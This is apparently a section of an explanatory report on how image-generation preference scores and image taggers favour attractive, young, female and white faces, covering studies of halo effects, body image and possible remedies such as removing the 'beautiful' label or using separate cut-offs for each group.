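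The main test compares only the two photographs in each set, because neither contains a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to rank the person they found more attractive higher, whether the instructions mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018) or taste (p = 0.0006). The tendency was weaker in the fidelity group, but the evidence for this difference is less strong. Its p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.056. These p-values don't measure the size of the effect.

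Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have given a face a lower rating because they had ranked it last. The photographs may also have differed in quality. A celebrity at a photo shoot has better lighting than one photographed in the street, and may look more attractive for that reason. The researchers checked that none of the photographs had the label "blurry", but this doesn't rule out differences in lighting.

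The deception could also affect the rankings, because someone who believes that every face is generated may mistake uneven teeth or blotchy skin for a rendering error. They would be misjudging fidelity rather than preferring good looks, but the less attractive face would still rank lower. Fame is a less likely explanation, since faces that participants found familiar did not rank significantly higher.

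### What looks could do to a leaderboard

Websites such as LMArena rank image generators by showing visitors two pictures and asking which they prefer. Under the Elo system, which is also used in chess, the winning generator takes rating points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard 10,000 times with the choices from their study, treating the photographs as one competitor and the generated faces as the other.

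| Faces in the contest | Average attractiveness | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Less attractive photographs | 34.1 | 1,438 |
| More attractive generated faces | 67.9 | 1,562 |
| More attractive photographs | 63.5 | 1,506 |
| Less attractive generated faces | 53.7 | 1,494 |

In the first contest, the generated faces led by 124 points, which means winning about 67% of the time under the usual Elo formula. The lead was 117 points among participants who had ranked by fidelity and 131 among those who had ranked by taste. In the second contest, the photographs led by only 12 points.

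The gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first contest and 10 in the second, so the two are not symmetrical. If each extra point of attractiveness adds the same amount to the lead, the results imply that this amount is about 3 rating points, and that generated faces would lead equally attractive photographs by about 19. On this rough estimate, participants did not see the generated faces as worse pictures. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that looks can outweigh quality, though it is better evidence that looks can decide between pictures of similar quality.

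Mannering and colleagues say the simulation shows a possible weakness of leaderboards but does not measure any real leaderboard. Real leaderboards also include many prompts without people, which would reduce the effect. Still, a developer who wants a high rank has a reason to train on preference scores. At least 10 of the 18 open models on LMArena's leaderboard in August 2026 had gone through some kind of preference training.

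### Which facial features raise the score

To find out what the preference models had learned, Mannering and colleagues used software to strengthen or weaken one facial feature at a time in 100 celebrity photographs. They edited each photograph four times for each of 40 features, which produced 16,000 faces. They then calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the models' scores.

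| Preference model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other feature |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |

"Attractive" had the strongest correlation for every model except ImageReward. CLIP, the general image model that several of these models started from, showed no such link, which suggests that the link came from the human choices.

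The features are CelebA's labels, and an edit towards "attractive" may also make a face look younger or more made-up, so the scores could reflect those changes instead. A regression on unedited celebrity photographs also found that "attractive" was the best predictor of HPSv3's score, well ahead of "wearing hat". But that kind of regression tends to keep one label that summarises several others and drop the rest, so it doesn't show whether the score depends on attractiveness itself or on traits such as youth and makeup.

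Tests with edited faces can also mislead. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of people and compared the scores. On generated faces, one popular scorer strongly favoured darker skin. On 210 photographs of real people, it favoured lighter skin, and the effect was less than a sixth as large.

The results on real photographs are the more reliable evidence. HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with human attractiveness labels in both CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. The researchers did not rely on the other four models for this test because they had been trained only on generated pictures.

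ImageReward's link may be weaker because it asked raters to judge fidelity, harmlessness and fit with the prompt, while Pick-a-Pic asked people to click the image they "personally prefer". But ImageReward also has a different architecture from PickScore and the second version of HPS, which could also explain the weaker link.

*HPSv3* (2025) reports that 89% of its raters were between 18 and 40, which its developers present as an advantage because it helps capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that the developers also removed disagreement. Raters had to match professional artists' choices 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs of pictures with over 95% confidence among raters. This kind of filter discards much of the personal taste in how people rate faces.

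### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues tested what happens when a developer uses the score to change pictures, which a correlation doesn't show. They used ReNO, a method that repeatedly adjusts the random noise a generator starts from to raise the score. They made 5,000 pictures with each generator from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 adjustment steps with HPSv2.1.

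Average predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. Raising the HPSv2.1 score, which is meant to reward fit with the prompt, gave users the opposite of what the prompt requested.

The attractiveness scores come from a network that the researchers trained on human labels in CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500. The network agreed with CelebA's workers on 81% of new pictures, but nobody rated the generated faces directly. A score of 0.87 therefore reflects how well a face fits those raters' taste.

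CelebA's labels mark women as "attractive" at a rate 40 percentage points higher than men, so changing men into women would by itself raise the measure. In a smaller run of 300 pictures, a classifier found that 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 changed the other way. A net change of 58 in 300 would add about 0.19 × 0.40 = 0.08 to the average, a small part of PixArt-α's increase of 0.72, so most of the increase must have another source. Youth is a likely one, because nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

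The smaller run also included prompts for "a face" and "an attractive face". Predicted attractiveness rose for all three prompts, so the faces looked attractive whatever the user asked for.

Guo and colleagues found the same conflict in pictures generally. They wrote prompts that asked for unpleasant effects, such as poor lighting, and had HPSv3 score both a picture that followed the request and a conventional one. In one example, the conventional picture scored 11.56 and the one that followed the request scored 0.17. A user who wants a scarred or tired face for a story may therefore have to work against the generator's training.

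Fine-tuning has a more lasting effect than ReNO because it changes the generator itself. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned one generator with HPSv2.1 and another with PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the average predicted attractiveness of the generated faces tended to rise, and the faces became younger and more often female.

### Attractive people and favoured groups

A bias towards attractive faces is different from a bias towards a group. A model could score attractive people higher within every race and still give all races the same average score. A model could also score white people higher than Black people regardless of how attractive they are.

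ImageReward comes close to the second case. It had the weakest link with attractiveness of the five preference models, but *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong racial bias. The researchers started with pictures of people of several races and used ReNO to adjust them to raise the score, with prompts that mentioned only a job. On average, 76% of the non-white faces became white with ImageReward and 89% with HPS. When the researchers lowered the score instead, non-white faces mostly remained non-white, so the change was not just a side effect of altering the picture.

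In comparisons of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest". PickScore, which was strongly linked with attractiveness, showed smaller racial differences, but raising its score increased the share of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

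The racial bias may begin with the people whose choices are used to train the preference models. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that the human choices behind PickScore and HPS favoured white figures, and that the models amplified this bias.

Skin tone alone explains little of the racial rankings. In Xu's test on real photographs, the unaltered picture had the highest PickScore, and the score fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker. This doesn't contradict the rankings, because people also recognise race from hair and facial features.

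Mannering and colleagues provide less evidence about race. Their classifier labelled every face in the 300-picture run white, both before and after the adjustment, so this run could not reveal a racial shift. After fine-tuning with PickScore, non-white faces commonly became white. The researchers describe the overall shift as towards "lighter-skinned" faces, but they classified race, not skin tone.

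### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

Some scorers affect a generator before any preference training. In 2022 LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, released the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a model that predicts how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that the predictor had scored highly.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor on about 1.2 billion captioned pictures. They compared how often words for different groups appeared in captions above and below a score of 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Captions mentioning women were above the cut-off more often than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were above it less often. Among the roughly 625,000 pictures above the cut-off, 15,706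 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay", 9 contained "transgender" and none contained "non-binary".

The counts for LGBTQ+ people partly reflect how rarely any caption mentions them, so the comparison with chance matters more. Even that comparison doesn't show that the predictor would score a man's portrait below a similar portrait of a woman. Captions that mention women may more often belong to posed portraits, and those that mention men to news or sports pictures. Searching captions for "white" also finds black-and-white photographs, not just pictures of white people.

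Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the gender bias is real. In Mannering and colleagues' edited faces, the predictor's scores rose with earrings and fell with moustaches, while "attractive" was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with the scores. The image-model company Krea also called the predictor "highly biased towards depicting women", in a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025).

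Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's scores to the preferences of a few groups of people. About 60% of its training pictures came from an English-language photography contest. Most of the rest were generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, usually with one rating per picture. LAION's founder used his own "subjective taste" to decide how to weight the sources.

A higher score for pictures of women doesn't necessarily mean more esteem for women, for the same reason that extra compliments from an image tagger don't. Taylor and colleagues connect the higher score with the "male gaze", the tradition of depicting women to please male viewers. They warn that adding more pictures of women to training data may make it easier to generate sexual images of women.

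### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a preference score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For other prompts, they replace the score S with

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. When attractive faces get higher scores, β₀ is negative. With β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 0, for example, a face with attractiveness 0.9 and a score of 10 drops to 9.1, and a face with attractiveness 0.2 and a score of 9.5 drops to 9.3. The plainer face now has the higher score.

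Software chooses the constants so that the corrected score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original score. The researchers used 1,000 pictures from each of five generators to set the constants and another 9,000 to test them. The table shows the correlation between score and attractiveness before and after correction for two of the four corrected preference models.

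| Generator | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.35 → 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| LongCat-Image | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.09 → −0.01 |

For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, attractiveness accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores before the correction and less than 1% afterwards.

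The correction can also remove information about quality. Misshapen eyes make an image worse and the face in it less attractive, so part of the original correlation between score and attractiveness is legitimate. Removing that part makes the score less sensitive to errors that a preference model should detect.

The correction may also take more points from women and light-skinned people, whether or not the preference model favoured them, because the CelebA labels behind A favour these groups. This could change the balance between groups, but the researchers did not report corrected scores by race or gender. They also did not train a generator with the corrected scores, so whether users would see more varied faces is untested.

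## What being judged less attractive does to people

People whom software rates as less attractive may come to think less of themselves, or others may treat them worse. Psychologists have studied both effects for decades, but mostly with opinions from other people and ideals from magazines and social media.

### Crediting attractive people with other virtues

*What Is Beautiful Is Good* (Dion, Berscheid and Walster, 1972) is the classic demonstration of the attractiveness halo effect. In the study, 30 men and 30 women judged strangers from photographs. They credited the attractive strangers with more desirable personalities and expected them to be better spouses and do better at work. The pattern was the same whether participants judged their own sex or the other.

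In *What Is Beautiful Is Good and More Accurately Understood*, strangers met for three minutes each and then described one another. Even after talking, they viewed attractive people more favourably. They also described them more accurately, meaning that the descriptions were closer to how those people had described themselves. One possible reason is that people pay more attention to someone good-looking. If so, less attractive people receive less attention as well as less favourable judgements.

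Beliefs about character can also affect judgments of looks. He et al. (2022), in *What is good is beautiful (and what isn't, isn't)*, found that information about people's moral character changed how attractive others judged their faces. This complicates the esteem argument, because raters who already think badly of a group may score its faces lower for that reason. A tagger trained on those scores would then repeat low esteem that existed before it.

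### The same people with and without a beauty filter

Attractive and unattractive strangers differ in many ways besides their looks, such as age, clothes or expression. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) avoided many of these differences by comparing portraits of 462 people with copies run through a popular beauty filter, which smooths the skin and reshapes features such as the eyes and nose. Each of the 2,748 participants rated ten faces from 1 to 7, without knowing about the filter or seeing both versions of the same person.

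The filter raised the typical attractiveness rating of 96% of the people and lowered nobody's. The study also reports a fitted line for each trait, from which readers can calculate the average ratings.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Without filter | With filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 3.57 | 5.01 | +1.44 |
| Intelligence | 4.25 | 4.71 | +0.46 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.05 | 4.35 | +0.30 |
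| Sociability | 3.95 | 4.68 | +0.73 |
| Happiness | 3.47 | 4.22 | +0.75 |

Among the unfiltered faces, a person rated one point more attractive was also rated 0.30 points more intelligent and 0.20 points more trustworthy. For each point of attractiveness the filter added, it raised these ratings by 0.32 and 0.21 points, nearly the same amounts. This similarity is a good reason to think that looks cause the better ratings. The filter raised sociability and happiness ratings by more than the comparison between people would predict (about 0.5 against 0.39), perhaps because reshaping the eyes and lips also makes a neutral face look more cheerful.

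These slopes allow a rough estimate of how a racial gap in attractiveness ratings would affect intelligence ratings. If raters found one group's faces half a point less attractive, the halo effect would lower the group's intelligence ratings by about 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 points. In this study, ethnicity had no significant effect on rated attractiveness, with or without the filter. However, each ethnic group contained only 50 people. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is around ±0.36 points, so the study could have missed a moderate gap.

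Participants rated women as more attractive than men but less intelligent, and the filter widened both differences. This fits the earlier point that compliments on looks do not necessarily raise a group's standing.

The link between looks and perceived intelligence also weakened among the filtered faces. Attractiveness accounted for 33% of the variation in intelligence ratings before the filter and 4% after. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that beyond a certain level, extra attractiveness adds little to perceived intelligence. They suggest that filters could reduce the halo effect. But that would require nearly everyone to use one, and anyone who didn't would look worse by comparison.

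### Language models choosing words for a face

In a later study, *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) gave the same 924 pictures to seven openly available language models that accept images, including Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral's Pixtral. Each prompt showed one face and required the model to choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". Of the 91 pairs, 39 described jobs, 41 described traits and hobbies, and 11 described circumstances such as wealth. The researchers varied the order of the options and repeated everything with three random seeds, for a total of just over seven million prompts.

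On average across the models, the filter made a significant difference for 83.8% of the pairs. This figure includes small effects of attractiveness, so it is not the share of answers that changed. Gemma, for instance, chose "accepting" over "racist" for 69% of the unfiltered faces and 71% of the filtered ones, and that pair is counted.

The halo effect concerns the 33 pairs that set a good trait against a bad one. The filter made a significant difference for 92.6% of these, almost always in favour of the filtered face. According to calculations from the averages in the study's appendix, the filter raised the share of favourable answers by about 16 percentage points on average, from 12 points for the model Molmo to 20 for Pixtral. The following figures are averages over all seven models.

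| Description chosen | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, not amateur | 35% | 65% |
| Confident, not insecure | 45% | 80% |
| Happy, not sad | 13% | 34% |
| Trustworthy, not untrustworthy | 63% | 79% |
| Honest, not sleazy | 77% | 81% |
| Obedient, not unruly | 61% | 61% |

The models' halo effect is strong for some traits and absent for others, and part of it may not be about beauty. The filter also makes people look younger, and smooth skin can look like make-up, which might explain the result for "professional". The models also had a forced choice, as ChatGPT did in the study of cities and countries.

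The attractiveness effect was stronger for women's faces than for men's in all seven models. It tended to be stronger for middle-aged people than for old people, and weaker for Asian and Black people than for other groups. The last result could mean that Asian and Black people are penalized less for plain looks, or that they benefit less from good looks. In the second case, even if a tagger called Black people "beautiful" as often as white people, Black people would still benefit less when a model went on to judge their character. Averages for each race, with and without the filter, would show which explanation is right.

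Race also affected the answers directly, in 62% of the pairs, compared with 69% for age and 76% for gender. Black people were the least likely to be called "educated", though this difference was small. The filter increased the gender differences in five of the seven models and reduced the racial differences in three. Gulati and colleagues suspect that filters reduce racial differences in the answers by making faces of different races more alike. If they are right, the reduction is not an encouraging sign for the beauty standard, because it came from removing some of the differences between groups' faces.

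In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) studied which details of appearance matter most by generating 500 faces, altering one feature at a time, and having six models choose between 25 pairs of descriptions. Clothing had the largest effect, while skin irregularities had almost none. This suggests the beauty filter influences models less by clearing blemishes than through its other changes, although the two studies used mostly different models.

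Kolli and colleagues compared groups by taking the standard deviation of the groups' average results. For two groups this is half the gap between them, so the figure of 0.030 for gender means that models chose the favourable word for women and men at rates about 6 percentage points apart. The figures were 0.038 for ethnicity, 0.069 for body type and 0.075 for age, with old people and obese people faring worst. The same features affected larger models' results, but less strongly. Current commercial models may therefore have a weaker halo effect than the ones in these studies, but neither study tested them. The licences of the face collections Gulati and colleagues used prohibit sending the pictures to services such as GPT-4.

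### What idealised images do to body satisfaction

Research on self-image is mostly about weight and muscle, and mostly about women. In *The Role of the Media in Body Image Concerns Among Women* (2008), Grabe, Ward and Hyde combined 77 studies and found that exposure to images of thin women was associated with body dissatisfaction about 0.28 standard deviations higher, which psychologists usually consider a small effect.

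Researchers have only recently begun to include AI-generated people in these studies. *Filtering Trust (2026)* had 296 women who regularly used social media rate ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female influencers. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about the role of AI in the pictures and did not tell the others. Body satisfaction fell on both measures in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups in how far it fell. The informed women lost more trust in technology.

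Everyone in the experiment looked at AI-generated influencers, so it can't show how much of the fall the pictures caused. Asking women twice within minutes how they feel about their bodies might by itself lower their answers. The experiment also can't show whether generated influencers are worse for viewers than real ones. Two more groups, one looking at photographs of landscapes and the other at photographs of real influencers, would have answered both questions. The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes an experiment that did have a comparison group. Some young women saw idealised AI-generated bodies, and others saw generated women of varied sizes cooking or painting. The newspaper reports harm from the idealised bodies but gives no figures, and the two sets of pictures differed in what the women were doing as well as in their body shape.

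Some experiments have found no effect. PsyPost's *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn't alter women's body satisfaction* describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 93 women to look repeatedly at women who were underweight, overweight or in between. But with about 31 women in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and would usually have missed an effect of 0.28.

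Telling viewers that a picture is unreal does not seem to help much. An earlier study, described in York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women* (2019), found that labels on retouched photographs didn't help much either, and that some made vulnerable women feel worse. Rejecting the ideal isn't a reliable defence either. *Feminist ideals help women critique toxic media* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which women who identified strongly as feminists readily criticised idealised bodies but were still vulnerable to their effects.

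Changing the pictures people see looks more promising. In an experiment with 509 women and 489 men, Rachel Rodgers and colleagues found that fitness pictures meant to inspire people harmed body image and that body-positive content improved it, according to PsyPost's *Fitspiration images harm body image*. *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation (2026)* tested posts that pair a polished picture with an unedited one, and found a benefit among 265 women. In *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use (2025)*, the reactions of 327 college women to fit, thin and plus-size bodies depended on how much they compared themselves with influencers, not on how much they used Instagram overall.

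### Seeing one's own face improved or marked down

A beauty score rates the user's own face, so experiments with pictures of other people may underestimate its effect. Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz ran an experiment closer to this situation with 187 adults. According to PsyPost's *Social self-comparison*, some participants used a slimming filter on their own image, some watched a video of another person using it, and a control group used a filter that only added a blue tint. The British Psychological Society reports that comparing oneself with one's own filtered face seemed to damage body image more than comparisons with other people's filtered faces. It also seemed to make people judge others' looks more harshly.

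A possible explanation is self-discrepancy, the gap between how people see themselves and how they would like to be. A filtered selfie shows users an ideal that looks like them, so it seems attainable. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviewed research on this and similar mechanisms in filters and avatars, and found only eight studies that met its criteria. None of the eight measured body appreciation, a favourable attitude to one's own body that is more than the absence of dissatisfaction. Researchers who measure only harm could miss people who are unaffected by the pictures or enjoy them.

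*Psychological Effect of AI driven marketing tools for beauty/facial feature enhancement* (Agrawal, Kondai and Vemuri, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of beauty scores. Participants used Qoves, one of the face-assessment services mentioned earlier. In 2021, 75 people saw a version that listed their facial flaws and recommended corrections. In 2024, 51 others saw a version with gentler wording, such as "concerns". The 2024 group felt worse. Going by the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen person from 2021 would report better feelings than one from 2024 about 62% of the time.

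Agrawal and colleagues conclude that softer wording may not protect people. But the participants in 2024 were three years younger on average, and three more years of social media had passed, so the wording may have had no effect on the results. Neither year included a comparison group that received no assessment. In the 2021 sample, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to see themselves as objects for others to look at, but this correlation does not show that Qoves lowered anyone's self-esteem.

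*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* reports a survey of 302 children in Mexico. Those with high exposure to generative AI averaged 2.1 on body satisfaction, against 3.0 for those with low exposure. The cause is again unclear, because children who are unhappy with their bodies may seek out flattering pictures of themselves. The size of the difference is also uncertain. The article reports that exposure accounts for 9% of the variation in body satisfaction, but its averages and spreads imply about 17%.

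Some users upload a picture and tell a chatbot to "rate me really harshly", according to CU Anschutz's *Why are teens asking AI to rate their faces*. Dawn Branley-Bell, a psychologist at Northumbria University, worries that a "4" from software feels like a measurement. Her concern is plausible, but The Korea Times reports that no direct research yet shows that AI beauty ratings cause harmful dieting or exercise.

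### Black women and mainstream beauty ideals

Grabe and Hyde combined 98 studies in *Ethnicity and Body Dissatisfaction Among Women in the United States* (2006) and found that white women were more dissatisfied with their bodies than Black women, by 0.29 standard deviations. This suggests that people don't simply absorb the ranking implied by their society's beauty standard, because if they did, Black women would be the more dissatisfied group.

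In *Social Comparisons, Reflected Appraisals, and Mass Media* (1999), the sociologist Melissa Milkie studied how high-school girls reacted to girls' magazines. Black girls mostly saw the pictures as aimed at white girls, and did not think that the people who mattered to them judged them by that standard. White girls also found the pictures unrealistic, but they believed that boys and other girls took them seriously. The Black girls were apparently protected more by their beliefs about other people's opinions than by their own opinion of the pictures.

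Software that tags photos might be easier or harder to dismiss than a magazine. A Black woman who has read about biased software can blame the software when it doesn't tag her as "beautiful". But if all her friends use the app, she can't tell herself it's meant for other people, as she might with a magazine.

Group averages can also hide harm to some members. In *The Blacker the Berry* (2001), Thompson and Keith analysed a national survey of Black Americans and found that darker-skinned women had lower self-esteem than lighter-skinned women. They found no such link among men or among women whom interviewers had judged highly attractive. The survey dates from around 1980 and cannot show what caused the difference, but a standard that favours light skin within a group would be expected to produce this pattern. Grabe and Hyde's result doesn't rule out such an effect, because questionnaires on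 body dissatisfaction mostly cover weight and shape, and a woman can be content with both but dislike her skin colour or hair.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have tested whether labeling some groups "beautiful" more often than others changes how people regard those groups. The halo experiments alter how individuals look, and the body-image experiments show people pictures without labels. In the study of which descriptions of portraits people found fair, each participant saw only one person. Hellman's objection to uneven labeling doesn't depend on such a test, but the claim that uneven labeling lowers a group's esteem does.

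Researchers could build a mock photo library with 40 portraits of people from each of two racial groups and ask participants to sort the pictures into albums. Every participant would see the same portraits with the same few ordinary tags, such as "smile", and only the use of "beautiful" would vary.

| Condition | Group A tagged "beautiful" | Group B tagged "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 12 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
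| Reversed | 6 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Even | 9 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| No such tag | none | none |

Software would randomly choose which portraits within each group received the tag, separately for each participant, so that no particular face could explain the results. Participants would then rate the attractiveness of new, untagged faces from both groups, to show whether their beauty standard had changed. They would also rate the two groups for qualities such as intelligence and trustworthiness and, as a measure of respect, say whose opinion they would want on a practical question. The researchers would repeat the questions a week later, since a short-lived effect would be a weak reason to change a product.

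Comparing the uneven condition with the even one would test Katzman and colleagues' claim directly. The reversed condition would show whether extra praise can raise the standing of a group that society usually ranks lower. Comparing the even condition with the untagged one would show whether the tags affect people even when both groups get the same share, which would be useful to critics who object to any appraisal of looks.

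Researchers would need to choose the number of pictures carefully. At label rates of 30% and 15%, a user who sees ten random portraits from each group has a 29% chance of seeing no gap or a gap in the wrong direction. Forty portraits, with a fixed number labeled in each group, would make the gap visible to anyone who paid attention, but also more regular than it would be in a family album. A positive result would therefore show that uneven tags can change people's minds, and a further study with fewer pictures would be needed to test whether they do so in ordinary use.

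The experiment would also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about 15.7/d² people. Suppose the uneven tags lowered group B's attractiveness ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and participants' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2. Then d is 0.17, and each condition needs about 565 people. If the halo effect lowered intelligence ratings by only 0.30 times as much, or 0.06 points, d would be 0.05 and each condition would need nearly 6,300 people.

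With a few hundred people per condition, researchers might find that uneven tags shift the beauty standard and wrongly conclude that they don't affect a group's wider standing. Having each participant rate many new faces would reduce the noise and the number of people needed. Recruiting enough members of both groups would also allow a test of self-image. Researchers could tell half of them in advance that the tags only reflect the taste of a particular panel of raters, which would show whether naming the source makes a missing compliment easier to dismiss.

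## Ways to reduce the harm: removing the label, equalising its use, changing the raters

Nobody can say how much good a remedy would do until someone runs such an experiment, so developers have to give its side effects a lot of weight. They can drop the label, apply it more evenly across groups, find different raters, or train a chatbot to decline the question.

### Removing the label

Google removed gender labels from its image tagger in 2020, as VentureBeat reported in *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*. This is a precedent for removing a label, but Google's reason, that appearance doesn't reveal gender, doesn't apply to "beautiful", which is a word about appearance. A developer who removes "beautiful" needs a different reason, for instance that the word is praise and no fact in the picture determines who deserves it.

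Removing the label is easy and immediately ends the gap in label rates, but the model may still compute a hidden score. A photo app could stop calling anyone beautiful and still choose the highest-scoring face for the album cover. Outside auditors would then have a harder job because they would have no tags to compare. A near-synonym can also replace the removed word. Between the 2018 and 2021 audits, Clarifai's "attractive" label disappeared and "beautiful" appeared.

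The filtering of ImageNet shows how a developer might remove labels in bulk. Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to flag offensive or sensitive categories of person, then paid online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining category brought an image to mind. They recommended keeping only categories that averaged at least 4. Compliments might well pass both tests. The students' instructions described sensitive labels partly as ones they wouldn't like to receive, and most people would like to be called "beautiful". The ratings measured how easily people could imagine a category, which doesn't establish that a photograph can show it. "Daughter" scored 5, although nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. A developer who wants to remove evaluative labels therefore has to exclude them deliberately. Yang and colleagues would probably agree,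 since they list "quantifying beauty" among ethically questionable annotations.

Their filtering also did not change the most popular part of ImageNet, and many vision models are first trained on it. Only three of its 1,000 categories are for people.

*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar filter that Facebook used for its automatic image descriptions. The company began with 200 common concepts and blocked 103, including gender words and "fuzzy" adjectives such as "young" and "happy". For the rest, it required the model to be about 80% confident, and up to 98% for sensitive ones. Such a threshold makes sense for "wheelchair" but not for "beautiful", because the model's confidence would only show how likely its raters are to call a face beautiful.

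### Describing people to blind users

Leaving out people's looks disadvantages those who can't see the picture. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, so they had reason to worry about wrong descriptions as well as missing ones. They wanted more detail about people's appearance than they usually get. One argued that if sighted people get clues from a photo, "we should be given comparable information".

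The tag "beautiful" may not be comparable information. A sighted guest who looks at a wedding portrait sees a face and forms an opinion, while the tag gives a blind guest only somebody else's opinion. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 preferred concrete details, such as skin tone and hairstyle, to labels for race or gender when the describer doesn't know how the person in the photo identifies. The interviews didn't cover words for beauty, but the same approach would work there. A description such as "dark skin, short curly hair and a wide smile" lets listeners decide for themselves whether the person is beautiful.

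Hanley and colleagues suggest that withholding every detail that hints at someone's gender could be paternalistic, because sighted people freely infer gender from such details. They also see limits to describing only what is visible. Somebody still has to choose the details, and each one matters more in a short description. A system that mentioned glowing skin for white women and glasses for Black women would bring back much of the gap without using evaluative labels.

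Some blind people do want looks judged, particularly their own. At least four apps will rate a blind user's looks on request, by what the AI treats as traditional beauty standards, and suggest changes, according to a BBC article reprinted in The Financial Express. Lucy Edwards, a blind content creator, told the BBC that before using AI she had gone 12 years without an opinion of her own face. The body image researcher Helena Lewis-Smith warns that AI often compares users with idealised Western looks, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. Vision Australia (2026) notes that research on the possible harms of these "AI mirrors" is still under way.

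People who check their appearance with an app often need to know something practical, such as whether their shirt is stained, and a compliment doesn't tell them. In *More than One Step at a Time* (2025), a study of blind people who wear make-up, one woman photographed her face and Estée Lauder's app responded "looks great". A second app, Be My AI, detected a spot on her forehead, but neither app detected the mistake in her eye make-up. A participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) wanted to know exactly where a wrinkle or spot on a dress was, and how certain the software's answer was.

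Blind users disagree about how much opinion they want from software. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024) found that people relied on Be My AI for colours and patterns, but some rejected its style advice because they thought humans should make such judgements. Others welcomed the advice and said it gave them confidence. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) found that the interpretations the same app added at the end of its descriptions made scenes richer, but some users preferred only the facts.

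An app can serve both kinds of user if it describes people concretely by default and gives an opinion only when asked, with a note on whose taste the opinion reflects. This would end most unrequested praise, but it would not help a dark-skinned user who asks and gets a lower score than she would have got with lighter skin. Katzman and colleagues similarly expect the right choice to depend on the setting. A social media company might remove a tag that a developer of tools for blind people would keep, because the developer considers leaving groups out of descriptions worse than an occasional wrong tag.

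### A separate cut-off for each group

If a developer keeps the label, the most direct way to equalise its use is to give each group its own cut-off. Suppose a model scores ten people in each of two groups on a scale of 1 to 5, and the app calls anyone above 4.0 beautiful. Three people in group A get the label, but only one in group B does. Lowering group B's cut-off to 3.6 gives each group three labels.

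| People | Scores | Labelled, cut-off 4.0 for everyone | Labelled, cut-off 3.6 for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4.6, 4.3, 4.1, 3.8, 3.5, 3.4, 3.2, 3.0, 2.9, 2.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Group B, lighter skin | 4.2, 3.9, 3.7, 3.3, 3.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Group B, darker skin | 3.5, 3.1, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

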